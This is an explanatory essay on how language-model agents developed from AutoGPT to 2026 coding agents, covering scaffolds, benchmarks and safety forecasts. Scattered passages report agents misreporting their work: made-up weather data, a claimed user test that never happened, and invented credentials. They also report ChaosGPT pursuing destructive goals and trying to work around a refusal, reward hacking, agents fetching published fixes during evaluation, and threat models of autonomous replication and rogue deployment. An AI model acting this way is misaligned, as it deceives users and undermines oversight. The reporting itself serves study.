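# From AutoGPT to coding agents: how views on language-model agents changed, 2023 to 2026

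## AutoGPT, BabyAGI and ChaosGPT in 2023: how they worked and why they failed at most tasks

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model works towards a goal in a loop, choosing an action and receiving its result at each step. Two open-source projects, AutoGPT and BabyAGI, drew wide attention to such agents in spring 2023. Both gave a goal to a model such as GPT-4, released by OpenAI that March, and let it run with little human help. They completed very little of what people asked. Agents with much the same loop now do a large share of programming work, so the loop alone cannot explain the failure.

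A language model generates text that continues the text it is given, called the prompt. On its own, it cannot open a web page or save a file, and it retains nothing between calls. Programmers let a model act through tool calls, in which the model writes a command in an agreed format, ordinary software runs the command, and the output goes into the next prompt. They give the model a memory by including the history of its work in each prompt. This works only until the history outgrows the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. The scaffold (often called a "harness" in 2026) is the software that writes the prompts, runs the tools, keeps the records and calls the model again. The model and scaffold together make up the agent.

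Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of Significant Gravitas, put AutoGPT on GitHub on March 30, 2023, as Kahn (2023) reported in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* Richards had first wanted a program that would email him the day's AI news. The venture capitalist Yohei Nakajima released BabyAGI on April 2. He said in Fast Company Middle East's *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI* that he had modeled it on his own working day, in which he does the first task on his list, adds tasks as they come up, and reorders the list at night.

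Neither AutoGPT nor BabyAGI trained a model. Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy* put AutoGPT at about 7,300 lines of code and the first BabyAGI at under 150. By April 12, AutoGPT had over 33,000 GitHub stars, according to Know Your Meme's *Auto-GPT* (2023). It passed 100,000 on April 21, when BabyAGI had about 12,000, according to Sequoia Capital's *Agents on the Brain*. A star is a one-click bookmark, so these figures measure interest, not use. But people did try the programs. VentureBeat reported that AgentGPT, a version that ran in a browser, had over 280,000 users within nine days of its launch.

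### The two loops

Dan Chen, in *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, read AutoGPT's code and found a simple design under the impressive demonstrations. One turn goes like this:

1. The user supplies a goal. The scaffold puts it into a prompt together with a list of permitted commands (search the web, read or write a file, run code, start another agent) and the history so far, up to the limit of the context window.
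2. The model replies in a fixed format. The reply holds its reasoning, a plan, a criticism of that plan, and one command. A separate call can ask the model whether the proposed action is a good one.
3. The scaffold shows the reply to the user and waits for approval. In "continuous mode" it skips this step.
4. The scaffold runs the command and records what came back, whether a page of search results or an error message.
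5. It adds the result to the history and can also save it in a database for later retrieval.
6. The next call begins from the longer history, and the model writes a new plan, which may reorder or replace the old one.

The database was usually a vector store, which holds each text as a list of numbers so that software can quickly find the entries closest in meaning to a query. The AI researcher Lilian Weng compares the store to long-term memory and the context window to short-term memory.

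AutoGPT thus kept its task list in the model's replies, while BabyAGI kept its list in the scaffold and divided the work among three prompts, which LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide* prints in full. The scaffold first sends the model an execution prompt with the objective and the first task, and stores the response. It then sends a second prompt with that response to get new tasks, and a third to have the model put the whole list in order, with the instruction "Do not remove any tasks." The scaffold then takes the first task on the reordered list and repeats the cycle. Nakajima's original took no actions in the world, and LangChain describes a program that can "pretend to execute tasks".

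### An ordinary goal over three turns

LangChain's guide includes the log of a short run with the objective "Write a weather report for SF today". The first task was to make a to-do list, and the model returned four sensible items, the last of which was to publish the report. The other two prompts turned these into a list of five tasks.

On the second turn, the task was to gather data on the day's temperature range. The model had no weather service or web access, but its output stated that the data had been gathered and gave a low of 55 degrees Fahrenheit and a high of 68. The list then grew to nine tasks, including research into historical weather patterns, and publication moved to the bottom. On the third turn, when prompted for current conditions, the model generated a report of clear skies and a range of 60 to 70 degrees, which contradicted the previous turn. The run then reached the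 programmer's three-turn limit without producing a weather report.

The code explains most of this behavior. The execution prompt includes no warning that the model can't look anything up. Each turn removes one task and can add several, and the ordering prompt forbids deletion, so the list tends to grow. Without the cap, the loop has no stopping condition. The contradiction arises because the scaffold saves the text of every result but retrieves only the titles of earlier tasks for the next execution call. The third call could therefore list the temperature task as done without having the temperatures.

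Market research, a popular use at the time, went wrong in a similar way. The developer Sully Omar told Fast Company Middle East that he had set an agent to research waterproof shoes and it had moved on to shoelaces. This kind of loop drifts easily because the only check on the task list is the model that wrote it. If one result mentions laces, the next call may propose a task about laces, which then returns more results about laces.

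### What testers reported

AutoGPT had real tools and did only somewhat better. In Tom's Hardware's *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI Are AI’s New Hotness, But They Suck Right Now*, Avram Piltch described asking it for a three-page website for an invented company that collects no user data. After 45 minutes and dozens of steps, it had produced the three files, but the privacy policy listed personal information that the company might collect. While writing a Windows tutorial, AutoGPT reported that it would test the text on a group of users. About ten seconds later, it reported that it had revised the text based on their feedback, although there were no users. When Piltch asked BabyAGI for five tutorials, it wrote one, replaced its list, and started again at number one until he stopped it manually.

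Chen's smaller examples show more clearly why the agents failed. An agent planning a child's birthday party tried to read a file named "daughter_preferences.txt", which did not exist. Agents that tried to open a tweet and got the error "403: Unauthorized" got stuck because their plans did not account for the possibility that the site might respond differently to a logged-in user. Sequoia Capital added that agents started every run from scratch and so learned nothing from earlier attempts.

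Some users reported better results. Kahn mentions people who had used the programs to research products, prepare for podcasts, and write and debug software. But much of this evidence came from users' own posts and videos, and Chen called the demonstrations "cherry-picked". The project's page, Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, warned that the program might not perform well in complex business settings and asked anyone who found that it did to share their results.

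ChaosGPT was AutoGPT with a hostile goal. In a video posted on April 5, a user gave it five objectives, which The Quint lists: destroy humanity, establish global dominance, cause chaos and destruction, control humanity through manipulation, and attain immortality. The user also switched on continuous mode. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023) reports that the program then searched Google for the most destructive weapons, found the Soviet Tsar Bomba, and planned to tweet about it to attract followers. It started a helper agent on the older GPT-3.5 model, which responded that it was focused on peace. An attempt to get around this response failed, and ChaosGPT went back to Google. Its only effects at that point were two tweets from an account with 19 followers. The account later passed 7,000 followers, according to IFLScience.

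The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* said that ChaosGPT lacked both the intelligence and the means to do harm, but that such agents were a step towards dangerous autonomous AI. Other safety writers made more specific predictions based on these programs. The episode itself shows only that the model driving ChaosGPT went along with the goals, so incompetence did more than refusal to keep the program harmless.

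### Why small errors sink long tasks

Much of this can be described with simple arithmetic. Suppose a task has n steps, each step succeeds with probability p independently of the others, and any failure ruins the task. Then the task succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 95% per step, a 20-step task succeeds about 36% of the time and a 100-step task about 0.6%. At 99% per step, those figures rise to about 82% and 37%. A model can therefore look competent at every step and still almost never finish a long task. A modest gain per step can also look like a sudden jump on long tasks, since going from 95% to 99% roughly doubles the success rate over 20 steps but multiplies it about sixtyfold over 100.

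But people often fail at individual steps and still finish long projects, because they notice and fix their mistakes. If an agent with a 95% chance of success on each attempt catches nine in ten of its failed steps and retries each of those once, it completes a step with probability 0.95 + (0.05 × 0.9 × 0.95), or about 99.3%. It then completes 20 steps about 86% of the time, compared with 36% without retries. The model is no better at first attempts, but the agent can now correct errors, which depends on feedback. The agent gets an error message when a program fails, but no such signal when it makes up a temperature.

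That calculation assumes each retry is a fresh attempt. An agent that responds to an error by issuing the same command again, as the loops of 2023 often did, gains nothing from the retry. Dependence between steps can also push the success rate below pⁿ. *Why agents fall apart over long horizons* cites 2025 work by Sinha and colleagues in which accuracy per step fell as a run grew longer. The formula is therefore a fair first guess only for an agent that cannot correct itself.

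### METR's test of GPT-4 and Claude agents

The reviews of spring 2023 were anecdotal. In December, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, published a more careful test, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) wanted to know how close agents were to "autonomous replication and adaptation", which means earning money, buying computing power, installing copies of themselves and changing course when a plan fails. They chose 12 tasks that they thought were easier than autonomous replication.

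Three of the study's four agents were built on versions of GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude. The simplest agent could run commands on a computer and write down its reasoning, and it dropped its oldest actions when the context window filled up. The other three could also browse the web and hand subtasks to new copies of the model, each starting with an empty context. A human overseer checked risky actions and overrode the models' refusals, but generally gave no help.

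Of the 48 runs, nine succeeded and three partly succeeded. All four agents found a password in a file system. Two made a phone call through an online service, two found an election figure on Wikipedia, and one listed the most-read BBC articles. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks, including setting up a usable Bitcoin wallet, counting the dogs in a picture and installing an open-source language model on a rented server. Each agent tried each task only once, so the exact count means little, but the difference in results between short and long tasks is less likely to be due to chance.

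Decomposition, the splitting of a task into subtasks for separate model calls, can lose information, as one run of more than a hundred actions shows. The goal was to obtain a Harvard student's login details with a phishing email (the student had consented, and the overseers intercepted the messages). GPT-4 delegated the background research but left the word "Harvard" out of the instructions, and the copy that did the research studied a different person with the same name. The agent then wrote a fake login page from a verbal summary of the real one, and the result was unconvincing. It ended up repeatedly clicking the wrong element on a web host's sign-up page.

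For one of the four agents, more than half of the unfinished tasks ended in such loops. Agents also invented names and email addresses, or blamed their credentials for a mistake in their own code. When asked to make sure that its scaffold would always restart, the Claude agent issued a command that would have shut the scaffold down if it had been running on that machine. But the agents recovered from some mistakes, especially when an error message was informative.

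Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from able to replicate on their own. They were equally firm that the results did not set an upper bound on what the same models could do. Scaffolding and prompting seemed to make a large difference, and hardly anyone had yet done serious research on either. Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) might also help. The public GPT-4, which OpenAI had fine-tuned to be helpful and harmless, completed a few more tasks than a pre-release version, but the pre-release version also had a much shorter context window, which weakens the comparison. They declined to forecast how larger models would perform. They thought the tendency to get stuck in repetitive loops was unlikely to improve predictably with scale, and that their tests could not give good assurance about a next generation with, say, a hundred times the effective training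 compute.

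## What made coding agents work, and how much the scaffold contributes

In late 2023, METR's testers suspected that better scaffolding would get much more out of GPT-4. The following May, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues at Princeton (2024) showed in *SWE-agent* that it could, at least in programming. They redesigned the commands the model used, without changing the model. They tested the agent on SWE-bench, a benchmark of 2,294 real GitHub issues from 12 Python projects. The agent receives an issue and the project's code, and solves the task if hidden tests pass after its changes.

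### Commands built for a model

The obvious way to let a model program is to give it a shell, the ordinary command line. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo used one badly. The shell has no simple command for changing a few lines of a file and raises no objection to a broken edit, and a search can flood the context window with irrelevant matches. SWE-agent supplied its own commands for these jobs:

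- The file viewer shows at most 100 numbered lines at a time.
- The edit command replaces a range of lines and displays the new version. A syntax checker rejects a faulty edit, and the scaffold asks the model to try again.
- A search lists up to 50 matches. If there are more, it lists none and suggests a narrower query.

The scaffold also shortens every output except the latest five to a single line.

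On SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset, GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.7% of tasks when a search program picked out relevant files and the model wrote its fix in one go. With a shell and a loop it solved 11%, and with SWE-agent 18%. On the full benchmark, SWE-agent solved 12.5%, against a previous best of 3.8%. Its Lite score fell to 10.3% without the edit command, and to 12.7% when it showed the model whole files instead of 100 lines. With a search tool that displayed matches one by one, as a human's editor does, the agent scored 12%, below the 15.7% it scored with no special search. The model paged through every match until it ran short of money or context.

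The increase from 2.7% to 11% is roughly what any working scaffold adds to a bare model, and the increase from 11% to 18% is what an elaborate scaffold adds over a simple one. Most of the later dispute is about the second gain, though people often argue about it using evidence for the first.

By 2026 an elaborate scaffold added very little for the best models on this kind of task. The SWE-agent team now maintains mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a shell and very little else. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of eleven agents' source code, describes this minimal design as a deliberate test of how far a model's ability can replace scaffolding. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran Claude Opus 5.5 on 391 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of the benchmark. It solved 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent and 95.1% in Claude Code, Anthropic's much larger scaffold. They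 also removed Claude Code's file-editing tools and ran Claude Opus 5 on 45 hard tasks. Its score changed by at most one task, whereas GPT-4 Turbo had lost over two-fifths of its successes without its edit command.

The rise from 11% to 93% overstates the progress, because the two scores come from different subsets and recent models may have been trained on some of these public fixes. The rise is still far too large for any change in the scaffold to explain, since both agents were little more than a loop and a shell.

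### Training on whole tasks

GPT-4 learned mostly by predicting text, and OpenAI then fine-tuned it on people's judgments of its answers. Neither step rewarded it for finishing a long task. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training algorithm makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. The training is end-to-end when the score depends only on the final result. The model has to learn on its own which file to open, when to run the tests and when to give up on a plan. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, drew wide attention to this kind of training as a way to improve reasoning. OpenAI used reinforcement learning on real programming tasks to train the model behind its Codex agent, released in May 2025.

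One common method, which DeepSeek published and used for its R1 model, has a simple core. The model makes several attempts at the same task, and attempt *i* earns a reward rᵢ of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. Its advantage is

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (the average reward of the group).

Training then raises or lowers the probability of what the model wrote in each attempt in proportion to Aᵢ (the full method also rescales the advantages). If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so each success gets an advantage of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. On long tasks, the agents of early 2023 would have had hardly any successes to learn from because their errors compounded, so there is reason to doubt that this training could have made them work.

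Programming suits this training because tests can grade thousands of attempts without a human. The agent can also run tests while it works, which gives it the feedback that AutoGPT often lacked. Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* accordingly advises users to give Claude checks that are as quantitative as possible. The Claude Code team told the programmer Simon Willison that it had rewritten Bun, the software that runs Claude Code, in another programming language, and stressed that such a rewrite needs a good test suite.

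But tests are imperfect graders, so a model trained this way can learn reward hacking, exploiting the grading instead of doing the task. Agents also find shortcuts during evaluation. Liu and Han discarded their early runs because, in 71% of trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent had used its web access to fetch the published fix from GitHub.

The leading labs publish little that would separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of larger models or better data. Comparisons with a fixed scaffold do show that the models improved greatly, whatever the mix of causes.

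### The loop in Claude Code

Claude Code came out in 2025. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a three-phase loop of gathering context, taking action and verifying the result. If a user asks it to fix failing tests, the model might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant source files, read and edit them, and run the tests again. The model picks each step after seeing the result of the last, rather than following an order set by the scaffold.

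For *Dive into Claude Code* (2026), Liu, Zhao and colleagues read the agent's source code and found a plain loop that calls the model, runs the tools it asks for, and repeats. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) prints a complete example in 18 lines, and the loop ends when the model chooses an action called "finish".

Claude Code drops the fixed planning steps of AutoGPT and BabyAGI. It provides a to-do list as a tool, and the model decides what goes on it. *The Zen of Claude Code*, a programmer's blog post, describes this as a move from complex, brittle scaffolding to a simple loop. That contrast is a little overstated, because AutoGPT's loop was also short. The bigger difference is that Claude Code leaves the planning to its model, which is capable of it.

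The program around the loop is large. Liu and colleagues cite an estimate that only 1.6% of Claude Code's code concerns the AI's decisions. The rest checks permissions, recovers from errors, stores sessions and manages the context window. Five procedures for saving space in that window run before every call to the model, and a subagent (a second copy of the model with its own context window) returns only a summary of its work. Much of this code serves safety and convenience, so its size is a poor measure of its effect on scores. According to podcast notes in *All insights*, Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, has said that extra scaffolding might extend a model's ability by 10 to 20% in some domain, and that the alternative is to wait for the next model.

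### Evidence for a large effect

The most striking counterexample to Cherny's modest figure comes from CORE-Bench Hard, a benchmark on which an agent receives the code and data of a published paper and must install the software, run it and answer questions about the results. The Princeton team behind it had tested many models in one standard scaffold, CORE-Agent. Then the researcher Nicholas Carlini ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code. The leaderboard's pages for *CORE-Bench Hard*, *CORE-Agent* and *Claude Code* give these automatically graded scores:

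| | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Effect of changing scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% | −8.9 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% | +35.6 points |
| Effect of changing model | −8.9 points | +35.6 points | |

Starting from Opus 4.1 in CORE-Agent, changing only the model or only the scaffold lowers the score by nine points, while changing both raises it by 27. The scaffold's contribution here therefore depends on the model it is paired with. Averaging attributes 13 points each to the scaffold and the model, but no single change of either one produced a gain of that size.

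Each cell is a single run over 45 tasks, so the nine-point differences may be noise. Opus 4.1 also dropped from 51.1% to 42.2% in CORE-Agent because the testers gave it a larger reasoning budget. Noise of that size can't plausibly explain a 36-point gap.

In December 2025, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reported that hand checking had raised the top score to about 95%. The automatic grader had rejected correct answers on eight tasks, and a ninth had become impossible because a dataset was no longer online. The team regraded only the top-scoring run by hand, so the fair comparison is still 78% against 42%.

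*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) found a large effect in a much more tightly controlled test. Lewis ran a small open model, Qwen3.6, on 169 SWE-bench Verified tasks with a context window of only 20,480 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word). The plain version of the scaffold kept the whole history in view and stopped when the window was full. The other version shortened old tool outputs as space ran out, prompted the model to change course when it repeated a failing command, and repaired a few predictable command errors. The number of solved tasks rose from 43 to 72. Without retuning, the same changes raised three other models' totals from 22 to 53, 16 to 25, and 32 to 54. Lewis tested the changes only together, so how much each one contributed is unknown.

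*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu et al., 2026) collects many such cases and argues that, for long tasks and leading models of comparable ability, scores often vary at least as much with the scaffold as with the model. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, six leading models scored within 4.9 points of one another in a standard scaffold, while Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points when it was moved to Claude Code.

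The case for disclosing the scaffold is strong, but the broader thesis depends heavily on comparing only "comparable" models. Among models that score almost the same, nearly any scaffold effect will look larger than the model effect. A collection of published gains also tends to leave out scaffold changes that produced no improvement.

### Evidence for a small effect

METR has compared scaffolds on its time-horizon measure. The 50% time horizon is the length of task, in working time for a human expert, that an agent completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR times skilled people on software tasks, runs the agent on the same tasks, and fits a logistic curve to its successes. In simplified form the curve is

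p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ),

where *t* is the human time, *b* sets how steeply success falls off, and *h* is the horizon, since p = 50% when t = h. A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of tasks. It does not mean that the agent runs for two hours.

In February 2026 METR measured the time horizon of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a bare loop of action and result. Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of bootstrap samples (random resamples of the data), so neither scaffold had a clear advantage. With GPT-5, OpenAI's Codex scaffold beat METR's Triframe in 14.5% of samples, which leans towards Triframe but is not statistically significant. Triframe is more elaborate than ReAct, with one model call to advise, several to propose actions and several to rate them. The GPT-5 result therefore compares a company's product with a general scaffold, and is little evidence about whether simple scaffolds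 do as well.

METR checked whether Claude Code had run out of tokens, but quadrupling its token budget barely changed its time horizon. METR also noticed habits better suited to interactive use than to a test. GPT-5 in Codex ended runs by offering further help, even though no user was present. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code reached the last item of its plan, found that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway.

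Many programmers found this hard to believe. In April 2026, critics on the forum LessWrong argued in *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* that much of the practical progress of 2025 had come from Claude Code and Codex, and wrongly said that METR had tested neither. After a commenter pointed out the error, they added a correction to the post, and one of them called METR's finding "really surprising". They also said METR had too few long tasks to measure the newest models, and a METR employee agreed that Opus 4.6 was beyond what the task set could measure accurately. A test with wide error margins can also miss a real difference between scaffolds, so METR's result is stronger evidence against a dramatic advantage on its tasks than against a moderate one.

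*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, July 2026) compared three open-source scaffolds with two models on 50 command-line tasks. For the same model, pass rates differed between scaffolds by 0 to 8 percentage points. With the same Qwen model, tokens per solved task ranged from about 28,000 in the Goose scaffold to over 1.1 million in OpenCode, a roughly 40-fold difference. The difference in cost would be smaller, because providers charge less for text they have already processed, and part of the token gap may come from how each scaffold counts tokens. With both models, Goose tended to stop when stuck, whereas OpenHands more often submitted a wrong answer or used up its turns.

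Scaffolds from AI companies have no clear general advantage over neutral ones. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026, revised in September) compared them on 80 private tasks that the models could hardly have seen in training. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's scaffold and 50% in deepagents, a neutral one. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's scaffold and 54.4% in deepagents. The margins of error allow for a difference of several points in either direction. Deepagents was slower. With Opus, it hit the 20-minute limit in 32 of 160 runs, compared with one for Anthropic's scaffold, although 11 of those 32 runs had already produced a correct fix.

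In the near tie for Opus, Anthropic's scaffold trailed by 9 points on repairs to existing projects but led by 24 on programming-contest problems. Arjmandi split the tasks this way after seeing the data, and only 19 were contest problems, so the difference needs to be tested on new data.

In October, Liu and Han compared the effect of changing an agent's scaffold with that of running the same agent twice. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On 45 hard SWE-bench tasks, a rerun changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, from pass to fail or the reverse. Changing the scaffold also changed 13%, while changing the model changed 26%. On a larger set of about 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent were 0.2 points apart when averaged over four models.

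They also calculated that with only 45 tasks, a real difference of 13 points would be statistically significant about half the time. Many published claims that one scaffold outperforms another rest on smaller differences, often from single runs. The study does not strictly refute Zhang and colleagues, because their thesis covers only models of similar strength and the seven models tested ranged widely in ability. But it leaves much less reason to attribute a gap of a few points to the scaffold.

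### Bottlenecks and fit

These results can be reconciled if a scaffold matters most where it removes a particular bottleneck. Lewis's experiment is the best test of this idea because it varied the bottleneck, the size of the context window, while keeping the tasks the same. With a window of 20,480 tokens, the improved scaffold solved 29 more tasks than the plain one. With 43,008 tokens, it solved 11 more (87 against 76). With 262,144 tokens, almost no run filled the window and the gain disappeared, with the improved scaffold solving 101 tasks and the plain one 102. Enlarging the window also helped the plain scaffold more than managing a small window well did, which suggests that longer context windows could make some scaffolding unnecessary.

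SWE-agent fits the same pattern. GPT-4 Turbo had trouble editing files through a shell, so a better edit command helped it. Opus 5 does not have this trouble. Liu and Han found another likely bottleneck when one Qwen model scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds. The model's replies sometimes hit a length limit, and OpenCode, unlike Claude Code, did not prompt it to continue. On the tasks where this had happened, successes rose from 86 to 99 of 146 attempts with a higher limit, which is consistent with this explanation but not statistically significant.

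In an extreme case, from a study cited by Liu and Han, a barely working scaffold's score rose from 19% to 73% once its programmers had connected it properly to the benchmark. This result belongs with the first question, what any working scaffold adds, and it shows that differences between scaffolds' scores can come from faulty connections to the benchmark.

The CORE-Bench results are harder to reconcile with the others. The CORE-Bench team offered two guesses: that Anthropic had tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, and that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, written for weaker models, were now holding newer ones back. Neither guess easily explains Claude Sonnet 4, which is older than Opus 4.1 yet rose from 33% to 47% in Claude Code. Running Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent without the detailed instructions would test the second guess directly, but the team reported no such run.

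Independent evidence suggests that training can make a model dependent on a particular scaffold. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on one scaffold's records lost up to 29 points when moved to another, while untuned models varied far less. But Opus 5.5, a leading commercial model, did about as well in mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode as in Anthropic's own scaffold, which led by at most two points.

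Some effects still have no explanation. On the 45 hard tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher in OpenCode than in mini-SWE-agent, over two runs with each scaffold, but the difference fell below two points on the larger set. On FeatureBench, another benchmark Lewis used, the improved scaffold still made more of the required tests pass when context was plentiful, although it completed no more tasks. Because it is easy to name a bottleneck after a large gain has appeared, the idea is useful when it predicts where the gain will disappear, as it did in Lewis's main comparison.

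## What safety writers claimed about scaffolding, and what they revised

In spring 2023 none of these measurements existed, so writers on AI risk had to guess how much a scaffold could add to GPT-4. Several published their guesses within weeks of AutoGPT's release, and some included dates. A few later assessed how accurate their own guesses had been.

### Rapid gains from scaffolding

In *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* (2023), the alignment researcher Seth Herd drew on human psychology to argue that AutoGPT and BabyAGI had crude versions of three abilities that help people solve hard problems: splitting them up, checking progress and remembering what they have tried. He admitted that both programs were "limited and error-prone", but they had taken only days to build, so he thought improvements should come easily too. He expected "an internet full of LLM-bots" within a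 year.

Commenters objected at once. One had spent several days with both programs and found GPT-4 far less coherent in them than in conversation. He or she suspected that much of its coherence in chat came from the user's constant small corrections. Another argued that if GPT-4 could act competently in the world, a bare loop should be enough to let it, so AutoGPT's failure was evidence against the whole approach and not just one clumsy program. This commenter allowed that GPT-5 or a cleverer design might change this.

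The predicted bots did not arrive on time. A year later SWE-agent, the best coding agent of that spring, fixed one in eight of the issues on SWE-bench. Herd reviewed the forecast after OpenAI had released o1, and found progress "a bit slower" than expected, for two main reasons. People seldom write out every step of their thinking, so models trained on human text were poor at step-by-step reasoning until labs trained them specifically for it. The code behind most web pages is also messy, so agents read pages badly until they could look at them as images. Herd added that companies had been more enthusiastic about better models than about better agents.

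"A bit slower" understates the error in a forecast with a one-year deadline. The point about step-by-step reasoning is also a bigger concession than it seems, because Herd had expected the loop to supply planning from outside the model, but the labs had to train much of it into the model. He still thought that language-model agents would probably be the first dangerous general AI.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, was more cautious. He wrote in April 2023 that AutoGPT had so far accomplished next to nothing. He then listed what he expected to happen, but warned that much of the list would look silly by the end of May.

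| Mowshowitz's prediction, April 2023 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| In the short term, agents stay severely limited, with no run of major incidents or accomplishments | Right. METR's agents failed most of their tasks that December |
| The most useful early agents do bounded tasks of known kinds, and people check for errors | Right. Programming, where tests check the work, came first |
| Agents do much better with the next generation of models | Right, though new training methods mattered as well as size |
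| Economic effects begin with a model at about the level of GPT-4.5 or, if that takes long, in about a year | Right about the level, wrong about the year. GPT-4.5 and the first preview of Claude Code both came out in February 2025 |
| Assistants from Microsoft and Google overshadow agents for a while, and a human approves what they do | Right about approval, which coding agents still ask for. The rest is hard to score |
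| Chatbots start agents when a request calls for one | Right. ChatGPT did this with its Deep Research agent in 2025 |
| Prompt injection, meaning hostile instructions hidden in text that an agent reads, is a major problem | Right. Developers still have no complete defence |
| By the end of 2023, agents are loose on the internet that nobody can control or shut down | Wrong |
| Online worlds full of AI characters become popular within the year, multiply in 2024 and make virtual reality much more popular | Wrong. Early experiments appeared, but no such boom followed |

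Mowshowitz was right about the limits of agents and about what would overcome them. But most of his correct predictions had no deadline, which made them easier to get right eventually, and the three predictions that did have deadlines all missed them. The forecast about uncontrollable agents was wrong because agents that ran on GPT-4 depended on OpenAI, which could cut them off. A similar risk became a realistic concern only much later. In *AI #133* (2025), Mowshowitz was still asking where all the AI agents were. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the agents AI companies use internally could plausibly have launched a small "rogue deployment", in which agents operate without any human knowing, and plausibly had a motive to do so.

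At the end of 2023, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, gave the claim a unit. They surveyed techniques that people apply to a model after its main training, such as scaffolds, prompts, tools and fine-tuning, and asked how much extra training compute would have bought the same improvement. They called the answer the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with compute C scores p on a benchmark, and the technique raises its score to p\*. If a model without the technique would need compute C′ to score p\*, then

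compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

Davidson and colleagues' main scaffolding example is LATS, which searches through a tree of possible solutions. The model writes some code, tests it, estimates how promising each branch is, reflects on its failures and decides where to continue. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 in LATS scored higher than GPT-4 with ordinary prompting. Davidson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 took ten times as much compute to train as GPT-3.5. A model without LATS would therefore need more than ten times GPT-3.5's training compute to match GPT-3.5 in LATS, which puts the gain above 10. LATS also used about 80 times as much computation on every problem.

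For LATS on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, they estimated a gain of about 400 and called it very uncertain. They had only two data points for estimating how scores rise with compute. If a plain model gains k points for each tenfold increase in compute, the formula becomes 10^((p\* − p)/k), so a small error in k has a large effect. In an invented example, a 26-point improvement corresponds to a gain of about 400 if k is 10, but only 100 if k is 13.

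The gains in the survey support Herd less strongly than they seem to. Most of the techniques had gains above 5 and some exceeded 20, but the largest, over 3,900, came from fine-tuning GPT-3 to follow instructions and applied only to that task. The gains from scaffolds were measured on short, self-contained problems, so they are weak evidence about long tasks, and the survey notes that METR's agents had failed the harder ones.

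Scaffolds produced some quick successes outside programming. In 2025 the search company Perplexity built a rival to OpenAI's Deep Research in about two weeks. Perplexity's version scored about 21% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, compared with 27% for OpenAI's. One LessWrong commenter, who had been surprised that scaffolds hadn't mattered sooner, inferred from the short schedule that Perplexity had done little training. The other person in the exchange argued that scaffolds had added extremely little to general software engineering, and that labs could get most of the benefit by giving a model a few general tools and a lot of reinforcement learning.

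By 2026 some forecasts were instead underestimating progress. On January 14, a forecaster at METR made predictions about software engineering. A month later, the forecaster wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) that those predictions already seemed "much too conservative".

### The agency overhang

*The Agency Overhang* (2023), a post written soon after AutoGPT appeared, argued that a model that passed its safety tests might become dangerous after release if a better scaffold could quickly make it much more capable. GPT-4 already beat people at many quick mental tasks but could barely carry out a plan with many steps, a gap the post called an agency overhang. It said that a new scaffold or new training might close the gap within weeks or months, and that people would probably underestimate how fast that could happen. It added that a model good at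 programming might even write better scaffolds for itself, which would take very little computing power.

The post recommended a pause in large training runs. Researchers could then study agents built on weak models such as GPT-3, under tight security, and move to stronger models only once they understood the weaker ones. It warned against taking its argument as a reason to hurry: "Rushing to build agents would just make us less safe."

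Mowshowitz accepted the overhang but drew the opposite conclusion. He argued that people would turn models into agents regardless of advice, as ChaosGPT had shown within days, and that it was better for them to do so with GPT-4, which was too weak to do much harm, than with a far stronger model later. Society would then encounter more capable agents gradually and get some warning from their failures. The two positions differed mainly on whether restraint was possible. Building agents early would waste a pause if one were available, but otherwise waiting would only make the eventual jump larger. In August, Mowshowitz repeated in *AI #23* (2023) that nobody could hold agents back indefinitely.

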